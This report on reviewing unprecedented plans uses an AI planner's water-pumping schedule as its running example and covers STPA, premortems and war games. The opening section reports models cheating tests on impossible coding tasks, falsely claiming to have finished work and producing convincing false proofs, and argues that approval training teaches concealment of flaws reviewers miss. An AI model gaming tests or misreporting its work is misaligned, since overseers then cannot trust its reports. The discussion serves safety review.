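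Bowkis and colleagues argue that if people train an agent on approval, the remaining errors will resemble those that people don't spot. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewers catch 90 per cent of obvious flaws and 10 per cent of subtle ones.

| Planner | Obvious flaws in its plans | Subtle flaws in its plans | Flaws reviewers find | Flaws left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 20 | 92 | 28 |
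| Trained to avoid what reviewers catch | 10 | 20 | 11 | 19 |
| Trained, and now cutting corners that reviewers miss | 10 | 60 | 15 | 55 |

In the second row, training has removed most of the obvious flaws, so 18 of the 19 left after review are subtle. The errors are concentrated where reviewers miss them, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, but the plans are safer than before. The danger is that reviewers become overconfident. They now find 11 flaws instead of 92 and might conclude that the planner has improved about eightfold, although the number left after review has fallen by only a third.

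The plans become more dangerous only in the third row, where training has made subtle flaws more common. Training could do this if reviewers approve plans with subtle flaws. A planner might learn, for example, that reviewers like cheap plans and rarely check the spare capacity in the tanks. Bowkis and colleagues say that continued training could make errors harder and harder to spot, but they don't show how often this happens.

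Bowkis and colleagues give evidence that current models try to look successful. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Models have also produced convincing but false mathematical proofs. But people know about these errors because somebody caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check. The examples are reasonable evidence that training gives models a motive to conceal failures, but weak evidence about which failures get past reviewers.

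"Alien mistakes" are errors that a person would be unlikely to make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test for deception in another AI system and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The system under test could read the name and learn that it was being tested. Reviewers might well miss this error, because their checklists are based on human mistakes and no human colleague would have chosen such a revealing name.

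A strange mistake can also be easier to notice than an ordinary one, and anyone who looked at the file name would see this one at once. Their subtler example is harder to dismiss. AI models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from small clues, so a model could recognize a test from its wording, which a human reviewer wouldn't think to check. In a pumping plan, an alien mistake might be to open and close one valve 400 times a night, within its rating, to save a few pence. A reviewer would easily see this in a short schedule but could miss it among 5,000 commands.

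Bowkis and colleagues also expect that some future arguments will be beyond people's understanding, because they will use unfamiliar concepts or patterns that a machine has learned from vast amounts of data. People couldn't identify errors in such arguments. This step has the least support so far, since it lacks a clear example. Reviewers could refuse any plan whose safety rests on an argument they can't follow, but they would lose some good plans, and competitors might not be as strict.

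A reviewer can also go wrong when every individual finding is correct. Suppose a planner submits ten reports in favour of a plan, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If the reports' errors were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these hidden dependencies than human research, because copies of a model share their training. They also expect AI research to come in larger volumes, which would leave reviewers less time for each report.

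This step seems strong, partly because it doesn't depend on training for approval or on how clever the planner is. Reviewers could read only the few most important reports, but if the planner chose which ones, reviewers would be relying on its judgement again.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that undetected errors are so serious because there is no safe way to get feedback. In most fields, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. With a powerful AI system, people might discover a mistake only after putting the system to use, when it could be too late to correct. This part of the argument applies to some physical plans much more than others. A utility can reverse the flow in one main, test the water and undo the change, so even an error that every reviewer missed could be found while the harm was still tolerable. It could not do that with a dam that fails the first time the reservoir fills.

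## Analysing hazards without a failure history: STPA

Users of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) start from the losses they want to avoid, then ask who or what is supposed to prevent each loss and how that control could go wrong. Most lists of possible failures start instead from what people remember going wrong. Reviewers can use STPA on a plan that nobody has carried out, because the plan shows who will control what.

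### Safety as a control problem

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Older methods such as FMEA split a system into parts, study each part and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in their handbook on STPA that this works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together. It works for weight, since a machine weighs as much as all its parts combined, but it can go wrong for safety, which depends on how the parts affect one another.

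One of their examples comes from the coast of Washington state, where people travel between islands by car ferry. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed, and the device would have worked very well if an engineer had tested it in a garage.

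Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It acts on a process, such as the flow of water, and gets feedback about the results. Drawing on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, Google's engineers write in a USENIX article that any controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process, and feedback that shows the state of the process. Accidents can happen when any of these is missing or wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island had a goal and could act, but a misleading light gave them a false picture of the relief valve.

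An STPA analyst needs a description of the controllers and enough scientific knowledge to identify dangerous conditions, whereas an FMEA relies heavily on past failures.

Controls can also protect against causes that nobody listed. Suppose the water utility fits pressure gauges to its mains and programs its pumps to return to the old schedule whenever the pressure drops too far. When the forgotten factory starts drawing water at three in the morning, the pumps will switch back, even though no reviewer knew about the factory. Similarly, the steel box around the Boeing 787's battery is meant to contain a battery failure whatever its cause.

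### Losses and hazards in the night schedule

STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and then works out how those actions could come about.

A loss is anything the people affected refuse to accept, such as illness. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough. "The tanks hold too little water to fight a fire" is a hazard, whether the cause is a broken pump, a hot evening or a scheduling mistake. "A pump breaks" is not a hazard, because it describes only one part of the system. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint, a rule the system must follow.

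For the night schedule, the first step might produce this list.

| Hazard | Loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in a main falls low enough for dirty water to enter | Illness | Keep the pressure in every main above a set minimum |
| Water stays in a main until its disinfectant has gone | Illness | Replace the water in every main within a set time |
| The flow lifts rust off the inside of a main | Brown water and lost trust | Change the flow in old mains slowly |
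| The tanks hold too little for the morning or for a fire | No water when people need it | Keep a set reserve in the tanks |

### Who controls what

The control structure is a diagram with the most powerful controllers at the top. Downward arrows show the controllers' actions, and upward arrows show the feedback they receive. A table can hold the same information.

| Controller | Actions | Feedback |
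|---|---|---|
| AI planner | Sends a schedule every evening | Tank levels, power prices, electricity used |
| Operator | Approves, changes or stops the schedule | Tank levels, pressure alarms, customers' calls |
| Control software | Starts pumps, stops pumps, opens valves, closes valves | Tank levels, pressure at the pumping stations |
| Repair crew | Closes and reopens valves by hand | What the crew can see, calls with the operator |
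| Laboratory | Asks the operator to flush a main, warns the public | Water samples, a day after somebody takes them |

The table shows some weak points. The planner gets no information about water quality, so it could keep sending schedules that spoil the water. The repair crew changes the network, but the software gets no record of the changes. Neither problem involves a faulty part, and a reviewer can see both before anyone opens a valve.

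### Four ways an action can be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst takes each action in the diagram and asks when it would lead to a hazard. STPA lists four ways this can happen. The controller may fail to give an action the system needs, give an unsafe one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or continue it for too long.

Suppose one of the two reversed mains, main A, is six kilometres long and carries water east by day. Under the schedule, the control software sends the water west from eleven at night until seven in the morning.

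| Kind of unsafe action | Example for main A | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not turn the flow east again before people get up | Low pressure |
| Given when unsafe | The software reverses the flow while a crew has closed the only other main to the same streets | Low pressure |
| Wrong time or order | The software reverses the flow before the pumps have slowed, and the water surges | Rust comes loose |
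| Wrong duration | The software turns the flow back before the old water has left the main | Water without disinfectant |

These four possibilities apply to any action by any controller, so the analyst doesn't need a history of the system to use them. The list of controllers for the night schedule includes 12 actions, which gives 48 questions, far fewer than the 1,140 triples among 20 features of the schedule. There are fewer questions because the method follows the lines of control, so it won't prompt the analyst to look at anything outside them.

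Each of the 48 questions still requires knowledge. Nothing in STPA tells the analyst that a surge lifts rust.

### Why an unsafe action might happen

The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen or why a safe one might have no effect. Google's engineers group these scenarios into four kinds, and the example of the repair crew's closed main can illustrate all four.

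| Kind of scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller behaves wrongly | The planner's program has no rule about repairs |
| Feedback is wrong or missing | The crew notes the closed valve on paper, and the software's map still shows it open |
| The action never arrives | The operator cancels the reversal, but the valve's radio link is down |
| The process behaves wrongly | The valve closes as instructed, but it is old and lets water past |

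An FMEA of the equipment would probably find the radio link and the leaking valve but miss the absent rule and the paper note, because the last two can cause low pressure even when all the equipment is working properly.

A less obvious scenario comes from the question about duration. Suppose the water in main A moves west at 0.1 metres per second for eight hours a night, and east at half that speed for the other sixteen hours. It travels about 2.9 kilometres each way, so that length of water leaves the western end of the main every night and the eastern end every day. The 3.1 kilometres in the middle moves back and forth and never reaches either end. It leaves only when customers along the main draw it off, and by then it may have been in the pipe for many days and lost its disinfectant.

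Every pump, valve and tank would be working as specified, so a part-by-part FMEA would not list this hazard. The usual feedback, such as tank levels and pressures, would also look normal. If the laboratory sampled at the two ends of the main, it would test only water that had entered within the past day.

An experienced water engineer might think of this without STPA, but a reviewer who had never worked on pipes would find it by asking what happens if a flow stops too soon, and then what feedback would reveal the problem. The remedies follow from the constraint in the first step. The utility could take samples in the middle of main A and, every few days, let the water run east without a break. At the daytime speed, replacing all the water in the pipe would take about 33 hours.

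### How STPA has compared with older methods

The most controlled comparison is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), from the University of Stuttgart. The researchers divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault tree analysis (FTA), FMEA and STPA once, on a different system each time (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning). The students had to list software safety requirements, meaning rules that the software must follow to avoid harm. They did not know what the researchers expected to find.

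| Method | Average share of the requirements found | Average share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The students found about 36 per cent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, and took about 23 per cent longer. The STPA groups nearly used up the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with extra time. The students rated the three methods as about equally easy to use.

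The shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent because the researchers measured each method's list against everything the three methods produced. A danger that all the groups missed would not affect the figures. The experiment shows that students wrote longer and slightly more varied lists with STPA, but not that those lists were close to complete.

The experiment was also small, with only three sessions for each method, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's research group was developing software to support STPA, though it seems to have run the experiment fairly.

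The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American nuclear industry's research body, has also compared methods. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) reports that EPRI found no single method good enough for digital control systems. Fault trees did badly at identifying new kinds of digital failure and STPA did well, but neither alone could identify, evaluate and rank the hazards. Williams and Clark, of Sandia National Laboratories, therefore helped to combine the two methods by adding STPA's unsafe control actions to an ordinary fault tree.

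Williams and Clark tried the combined method on an invented system that feeds water to a reactor's steam generators. The ordinary tree gave 36 combinations of events that would stop the water, and the enlarged tree gave 256. Of the 220 new combinations, 120 mixed unsafe control actions with broken hardware and 100 involved no broken hardware. These counts don't show how much risk the older method missed, because Williams and Clark did not estimate how likely any of the new combinations were. Eight of the system's 18 digital components appeared in none of the combinations, so reviewers could spend less time on them.

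A blind test would be better evidence for a method meant to work without precedent. Analysts would study a system that had already had an accident, without knowing about the accident, and researchers would see which method led them to its cause. Leveson and Thomas write that some comparisons have been done this way, and that only STPA found the cause. They give no figures and refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops, so it is hard to say how many such tests there were or how many analysts took part.

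### A Finnish reactor and Google's quotas

Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tried the method on a system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. Used fuel stays hot after it leaves the reactor, so the plant keeps it in a pool of water. If the normal cooling stops, operators can use a backup system, controlled almost entirely by hand, to replace the water that boils away. Koivisto defined one loss (melted fuel) and two hazards: the water could boil down to the top of the fuel, or something could clog the channels that cool it.

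Koivisto compared his scenarios with the plant's own risk model, which engineers had been improving since the 1980s. The FMEA behind that model listed 40 failure modes in 27 components, and a separate study of human error added four operator mistakes. STPA found all of them and described the human errors in more detail. The plant's model had a single probability for operators failing to notice that they needed the system or failing to run it. His scenarios included an operator drawing on an empty emergency tank because the instructions were wrong or nobody had an accurate picture of the situation.

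Koivisto worked from the plant's documents and with its experts, so this was not a blind test. He still concluded that the benefits were too small to justify using STPA in the plant's risk model. STPA took extra time, and he thought FMEA was probably better for failures of single components. The experts he spoke to found the control diagram most useful, because it put information from many documents on one page and sometimes made a dangerous interaction obvious. He noted that the backup system was simple and had little automation, so a more complex system might have shown STPA's advantages better. His conclusion carries some weight because, unlike the people who wrote the handbook, he had no method of his own to promote.

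Google's engineers are much more enthusiastic. One Google program monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses, and reduces the service's quota if it consistently uses less. In STPA's terms, cutting a quota below what the service needs would be unsafe. The engineers had studied the program's decisions closely but had paid less attention to the feedback behind them, which came from a complicated calculation of current use. If that calculation came out too low, the program would work as designed but leave the service with too little capacity.

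In 2021, the program received a figure that was far too low for an important service and calculated a new quota to match. Google had designed the system to wait several weeks before applying such a cut so that somebody could object, but the system did not notify anyone. When the wait ended, the cut took effect and a significant outage followed. The system had been in a hazardous state for those weeks without yet causing a loss, and the engineers could have corrected it if they had been looking for that state.

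The account does not make clear whether the engineers analysed the program before or after the outage. If they did it afterwards, the case shows that STPA can describe such a failure, which is easier than predicting one. Google also says that it has used STPA on some of its most complex systems, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks, and has found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. That is impressive if most of the scenarios were serious, but the company does not break them down by severity and did not have a second team search the same systems with another method.

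### Does STPA find everything?

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA, their method, found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more in every comparison, and took much less time and money. The evidence that it finds more causes is fairly good, at least for software and human error. The claim about time and money fits poorly with the results from Stuttgart, where STPA was the slowest method, and Loviisa, where the extra time was a reason not to adopt it.

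Much of the favourable evidence comes from people who developed or teach STPA. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran workshops on the method for 59 of its staff. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports that they found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. John Thomas, who wrote that report, also co-wrote the handbook and is first author of an evaluation for American aviation, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). Regulators have good reason to consult an expert, but Thomas is not the ideal judge of a method he has a stake in.

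Other analysts have found problems that STPA missed. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, recalls two later analyses of an example from one of Leveson's books. In 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson analysed it with Alloy, a language for describing a design precisely enough for software to search it for flaws, and found some problems that the STPA analysis had not. Jan Sanders, a member of Ladkin's research group, then applied a third method and found more that Jackson seemed to have missed.

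Ladkin has his own methods to defend, but he considers STPA one of the better alternatives to FMEA and fault trees, which he thinks miss important hazards. He also warns against reading too much into comparisons that redo a published example, because nearly every doctoral student can improve on one. The warning applies to Jackson and Sanders as much as to Leveson, whose team redid an aircraft braking example from the aviation industry's standard. But Jackson and Sanders's results still disprove the idea that a finished STPA must be complete. They also suggest that a reviewer could have somebody analyse the same plan with a different method to look for missed hazards.

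The aviation industry seems to have settled on something similar. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents guidance for companies that already follow the usual safety assessment for civil aircraft. The guidance recommends adding STPA as a "supplemental lens", with each method meant to support the other.

### What the analyst has to supply

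An STPA can only be as good as the control structure that people draw for it. If the reviewers of the night schedule leave the repair crew out of the diagram, they will never ask what happens when the crew closes a valve. The diagram also omits links unrelated to control, such as the leaking pipe above an electrical cabinet.

NRC staff who attended the workshops said that the quality of an analysis also depends on the competence of the people who do it, and that the agency had no adequate criteria for judging either the people or their results. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project that spent several years applying STPA to an information system whose failure would have grave consequences. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project was not producing the expected results. To help decide whether it should continue, change or pause,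 an audit compared the work with SAE J3307, a 2025 standard that sets out the tasks and expected products of an STPA. Such an audit is much better at showing that the engineers skipped a task than at showing that a careful diagram leaves somebody out.

STPA also depends on people knowing what is dangerous. If nobody knew that bacteria could grow in standing water, the reviewers of the night schedule would not list old water as a hazard, and they would approve the schedule for main A even after working through all four steps. Boeing's engineers would have had similar trouble with the Aloha aircraft. STPA might have prompted them to ask how an inspector would notice a crack in time, but they already had an answer they trusted.

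STPA gives no probabilities, so a leak that happens weekly and a coincidence that might never happen count the same. This becomes a serious burden when the list of scenarios is long. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, added its own procedure for ranking the results because there were so many.

Leveson and Thomas would reply that probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software errors and human decisions are not random. This is a reasonable objection to false precision, and a reviewer with no track record would have little basis for the numbers anyway. Koivisto points out, however, that the exact risk is often less interesting than the ranking. The owner of an old plant or a utility with old mains has a limited budget and needs to know which repair would reduce the risk most. Designers have less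 need to choose, because many scenarios can be removed at little cost during design.

The lack of probabilities also limits how much a finished analysis can reassure a reviewer. Even if the utility fixed every scenario on the list, nobody could say whether the remaining risk was one in a hundred or one in a million.

### When the controller is an AI system

Researchers have recently begun to use STPA on systems that contain AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies it to three: a program that warns doctors to start tests early, an automatic insulin injector that learns how much each patient needs, and a model that generates content for a user. The work led to PHASE, a guideline on how to interpret STPA's steps for AI systems. The cases differ in how much control people keep. A doctor makes the final decision after a warning, but the injector gives insulin without anyone's approval.

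A safeguard can itself be a controller that goes wrong. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of a filter that checks an AI model's output and suppresses correct answers. The method therefore includes a second round of analysis after designers add a safeguard to the design. This partly answers Perrow's objection that every safety device brings new interactions, since the analysts look for those interactions before anybody installs the device.

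Losses can include more than accidents. *E-LENS* (2025) uses STPA to check the ethics of AI systems, and its examples include loss of fairness and loss of reputation. The night schedule could cause such a loss if it saved money by leaving the same poor district with low water pressure every night. A failure catalogue for water networks is unlikely to mention that. Case studies like these show that people can apply STPA to AI systems, but they are weak evidence that the scenarios it identifies are the ones that will later cause harm.

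STPA requires the analyst to ask how a controller models the process, because an error in that model can explain an unsafe action. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that a controller's model reflects the real process imperfectly and may be incorrect. The model is much harder to examine when the controller is an AI planner. An analyst can read the rules in an ordinary program and can interview a human operator, but a neural network's model of the water network is spread over millions of numbers that nobody wrote, and its own explanation of that model may not be accurate.

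The analyst can work around some of this by studying what the planner can find out. The planner of the night schedule sees tank levels, prices and electricity use, so nothing it sees would correct a false belief about the age of the water. A reviewer can work this out without looking inside the planner. But this only shows where a false belief could go uncorrected, and a capable planner might hold many beliefs that no reviewer would think to ask about.

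How much this matters depends on how the utility uses the planner. If the planner writes one schedule that the utility runs unchanged, the reviewers can analyse the schedule and ignore the reasoning behind it. If the planner writes a new schedule every evening, it is a controller, and its hidden beliefs can affect the water on any night. The utility could then have a separate, simple program reject any schedule that breaks one of the constraints, for example by leaving water in main A for more than two days. That would prevent the stale water, provided somebody had listed it as a hazard in the first step.

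## Premortems: imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem is a much quicker way than STPA to look for unlisted hazards. People who know a plan assume that it has already failed and write down why. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions, developed the method for business projects. Like STPA, it can be used on a plan that nobody has carried out.

### The procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a session that goes as follows.

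1. Somebody briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For the next few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason. They keep going round until all the reasons are on record.
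5. Afterwards the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

For the night schedule, the leader might say that a year has passed, the plan has failed, and the city has gone back to its old schedule. An engineer might write that reversing the flow in the mains loosened rust. An operator might write that the night shift stopped answering the pressure alarms because there were so many.

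Contractors at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, adopted the method soon after Klein's article appeared. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from EFCOG, an association of companies that run such facilities, describes their version. The leader asks people to imagine a failure so bad that they would avoid eye contact with a teammate in the street. They then write in silence, which can take 20 minutes, because the loudest people steer ordinary brainstorming. The contractors also suggest inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

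### Why it might work

Klein gives two explanations. The first is that being certain of an outcome prompts people to explain it. Someone told that the night schedule went wrong has to work out how, whereas someone asked whether it might go wrong can say "probably not" and stop thinking. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for looking back on an event that has not happened yet.

The second is that people can safely criticise the plan. A person who criticises a popular plan can look disloyal, but in a premortem everyone has been told to find fault. Klein describes a project to give military air planners new computer algorithms. One team member had kept quiet throughout a long kickoff meeting, but in the premortem he pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem, but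 had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein seems to have shown the same thing to a class in 2022. McDermott (2023), who attended, recalls that Klein gave the class time to read the workshop's agenda and then asked for questions or comments. She had noticed some oddities in the order of events but explained them away, and nobody spoke.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in the US government, warn that news of one could leak and reduce support for a policy, and that some participants might use it to weaken a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. That may help people speak freely, but later reviewers can't learn from the reasons for failure that the group listed.

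### The 30 per cent claim

Klein writes that a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that prospective hindsight raises people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Many later accounts repeat this claim. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper on helping patients to stop smoking, changes it to a 30 per cent gain in accuracy.

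According to *The premortem*, Collins's review of the evidence, people in an experiment by Mitchell and her colleagues gave about 30 per cent more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. The experiment did not assess the quality of the reasons. If the ordinary question brings ten reasons to mind, the premortem question might bring thirteen. The extra three could include the flaw that matters, or they could be wrong or repeat earlier reasons.

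In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) asked students to list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, some before a real exam. The effect on biases such as overconfidence depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on their content. A reviewer who struggles to think of a twelfth way the night schedule could fail might therefore conclude that failure is unlikely. That would be a bad inference for an unprecedented plan, because failures are hard to think of when nobody has seen any.

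### What the experiments measured

Most experiments on premortems have measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, each under one of five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

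Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the experiment could not show whether they were, since nobody carried out the plan. The later rise in confidence is a little worrying for a reviewer, because people who have fixed everything on their list may feel that they have fixed the plan. Students who saw a shortened fault tree similarly took too little account of what was missing.

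Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in *Premortem*, a later study at Michigan Technological University. They gave 53 students an invented plan in which a university hit by a security breach tells everyone to change their passwords within five days. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, it made no significant difference whether people did the premortem alone or in groups. A modest difference could easily go undetected with so few students, but the result is still useful to a reviewer who has to work alone.

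These experiments provide little evidence on whether premortems make dissent safe. The students had not written the plans and had no boss present, so they risked nothing by criticizing them. Any effect must have come from treating the failure as certain, or simply from being asked to think about failure. Other experiments at the same university tried to separate these two causes by comparing the premortem with a method in which people consider the worst case. With 72 participants, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons, though of different kinds. With 82 participants and an unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. Treating the failure as certain therefore seems to help, but not very dependably.

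### Did anyone's plan go better?

Two studies are more relevant to reviewers. In one, also from Michigan Technological University, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They used a short premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer. *Premortem light*, which appears to describe the same experiment, also reports that their plans were better.

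These teams carried out their plans, so the researchers could count mistakes rather than rely on opinions. But the exercises were short and the cadets saw the results immediately, so we can't learn much from the study about faults that take months to appear.

The other study tested whether people could find failures that a real project had missed. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan, taken from a real case, to modify a torpedo. The torpedo already had a fuse that set off the explosive on impact, and the plan added one that would set it off when the torpedo came close enough to a target. Senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method each team had used.

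Collins reports that the premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the "black swan" risks, which had surprised the original project team. This is the best evidence that premortems improve the content of a list of risks as well as its length. But the study can't have had more than about 25 teams, and engineers in 2016 may have known things about such fuses that the original team could not have known.

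The record from Savannah River is larger but less informative. Contractors there held 39 premortems of roughly three hours each and identified 1,232 risks, about 32 per premortem. Projects carried 425 risks into their official registers, of which 313 (74 per cent) came from premortems. Later reviews, which used guide lists and went through the work piece by piece, found the other 112, and these were about as likely to be serious as the ones from premortems.

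EFCOG concludes that premortems find "the vast majority of risks", but the 74 per cent is only a share of the risks that anybody identified. Nobody compared the registers with what later went wrong, so the figure doesn't account for dangers that both the premortem and the later review missed. The 112 risks found later are a good reason not to stop after a premortem.

### Blaming the weather

*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, describes three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people, who made predictions about basketball or American football, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some participants imagined that they had done badly and explained why. This made them less confident, especially compared with people who imagined doing well. But they also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, instead of their own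 skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to do anything that would improve their results.

These people were judging their own chances, and doing it alone, so the finding applies more directly to those who propose a plan than to a team reviewing someone else's. If the utility's managers did a premortem on the night schedule, they might write "a heatwave" or "a jump in power prices" and leave out "we never sampled the middle of main A". An outside cause can still be useful to a reviewer, because a good schedule ought to survive a heatwave. The leader could ask people to write, beside each outside cause, why the plan did not cope with it.

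### Imagined failures and remembered ones

The main objection to using premortems on unprecedented plans is that people base the failures they imagine on ones they remember. *Prototypical prospection* (2012) argues that people tend to picture a future event as a typical example of its kind. Reviewers who imagine that a water scheme has failed will probably think first of burst pipes and broken pumps, which are already in the failure catalogue.

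But *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking* cites research showing that people can think up "what if" scenarios without any earlier experience of the situation. A reviewer who has never heard of anyone reversing a main can still imagine how it might fail by combining what they know about rust and flow.

| Failure | What the premortem team would need |
|---|---|
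| The reversed mains shed rust and the water turns brown | One person who knows old mains |
| A crew closes a valve and notes it only on paper, and the software reverses the flow anyway | A repair worker willing to admit how the crew keeps its records |
| A factory draws a great deal of water at three in the morning | Somebody from outside the utility |
| Firefighters open a hydrant while the pressure is low, and a cross-connection lets dirty water in | Three pieces of knowledge, and somebody to put them together |
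| Water in the middle of main A moves back and forth until its disinfectant has gone | Somebody who works out how far the water travels each night |
| The reversals cause a chemical reaction that nobody has discovered | Knowledge that nobody has |

A premortem should do well on the rust and the paper note, since each needs only one person to say what they already know. The same was true of the algorithm and the laptops, and of many disasters, including the loss of Challenger, where people inside the programme knew about the leaking joints. With the factory, the result depends on who is invited, so the utility should choose its wild cards carefully.

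The hydrant case is harder for a premortem because Klein's procedure collects single reasons from people working separately. One person may write "low pressure" and another "cross-connections" without anyone linking the two. The team would need to go back over the list and ask which entries could happen on the same night.

A team told only that the schedule failed would be unlikely to think of the stale water in main A, because nobody remembers anything like it. The leader could instead describe a particular loss, such as people along main A falling ill while every pump and valve was working. The team would then have to find a cause that involved no broken equipment, and someone might calculate where the water goes. None of the experiments described above tested this version, which borrows from STPA the step of choosing the losses first.

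No version of the premortem would reveal the undiscovered reaction, but including a line for "all other problems" might lead the utility to try the schedule in one small district for a few months before using it across the whole city.

The silent writing also produces separate lists, and the team could use their overlap for a capture-recapture estimate of how many reasons everyone missed. In Klein's procedure, each person reads out only reasons that nobody else has given, so the overlap is lost. If the leader collects the sheets, the team can see how much the lists overlap.

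### Schelling's remark and war games

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, described the underlying limit in a 1987 essay on war games. He wrote that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2020). He called this an impossibility theorem and used it to argue that games can produce insights that analysis and discussion cannot.

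The remark is about one person's list. Something that would never occur to one person may be obvious to another, particularly one who is trying to do something different. In a 1964 exchange quoted by the gaming blog A Horse of Peas (2007), Schelling said that a game needs at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows everything the other is planning. Each side then has to react to moves it did not choose. A premortem lacks this, because everyone in the room is explaining the same failure from the same briefing.

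Schelling also compared a game to a picture with a hidden face. Whoever drew the face can't tell how hard it is to find without showing the picture to somebody else. Anyone who knew how the misleading light at Three Mile Island worked would have had similar trouble judging how it would look to the operators.

The utility could test the night schedule by playing it out as a game. One team would act as the operators and see only tank levels, pressure alarms and customers' calls. A second team would decide what the repair crews, the factory, the firefighters and the public did. A referee would work out the effect on the network and tell each team only what it would really know. Suppose some water turns brown. Residents complain, and the second team sends a crew to flush the main through a hydrant at the hour when the pressure is already lowest. People listing what could go wrong might easily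 miss this danger because it comes from the response to an earlier problem.

For twenty years before Pearl Harbor, the US Navy played war games about a war with Japan. According to Macmillan's *Game Changer*, Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, said afterwards that little had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks, which the games had not included. This is one commander's memory, and the Navy had many years to explore the possibilities, but it suggests that games can anticipate much of a war and still miss a tactic that no player thinks of using. A game is also limited by what its referee knows, just as a simulation is limited by its model.

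Games can mislead in other ways too. In the 1964 exchange, a critic named Levine objected that players come to see the scenario they have acted out as probable when it is only plausible, that people would read a game's result as evidence, and that players are poor substitutes for the people they represent. A man who took part in early Cold War crisis games told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that he had expected them to escalate easily to the brink of nuclear war, but after many games nothing much had ever happened at the headquarters of the American bomber force. Levine's last objection still applies to this result, because real leaders might have behaved differently.

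That objection is easier to answer for a waterworks than for a nuclear crisis, because the repair crew and the operators who will run the night schedule can play themselves.

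## Using AI systems to search for failures

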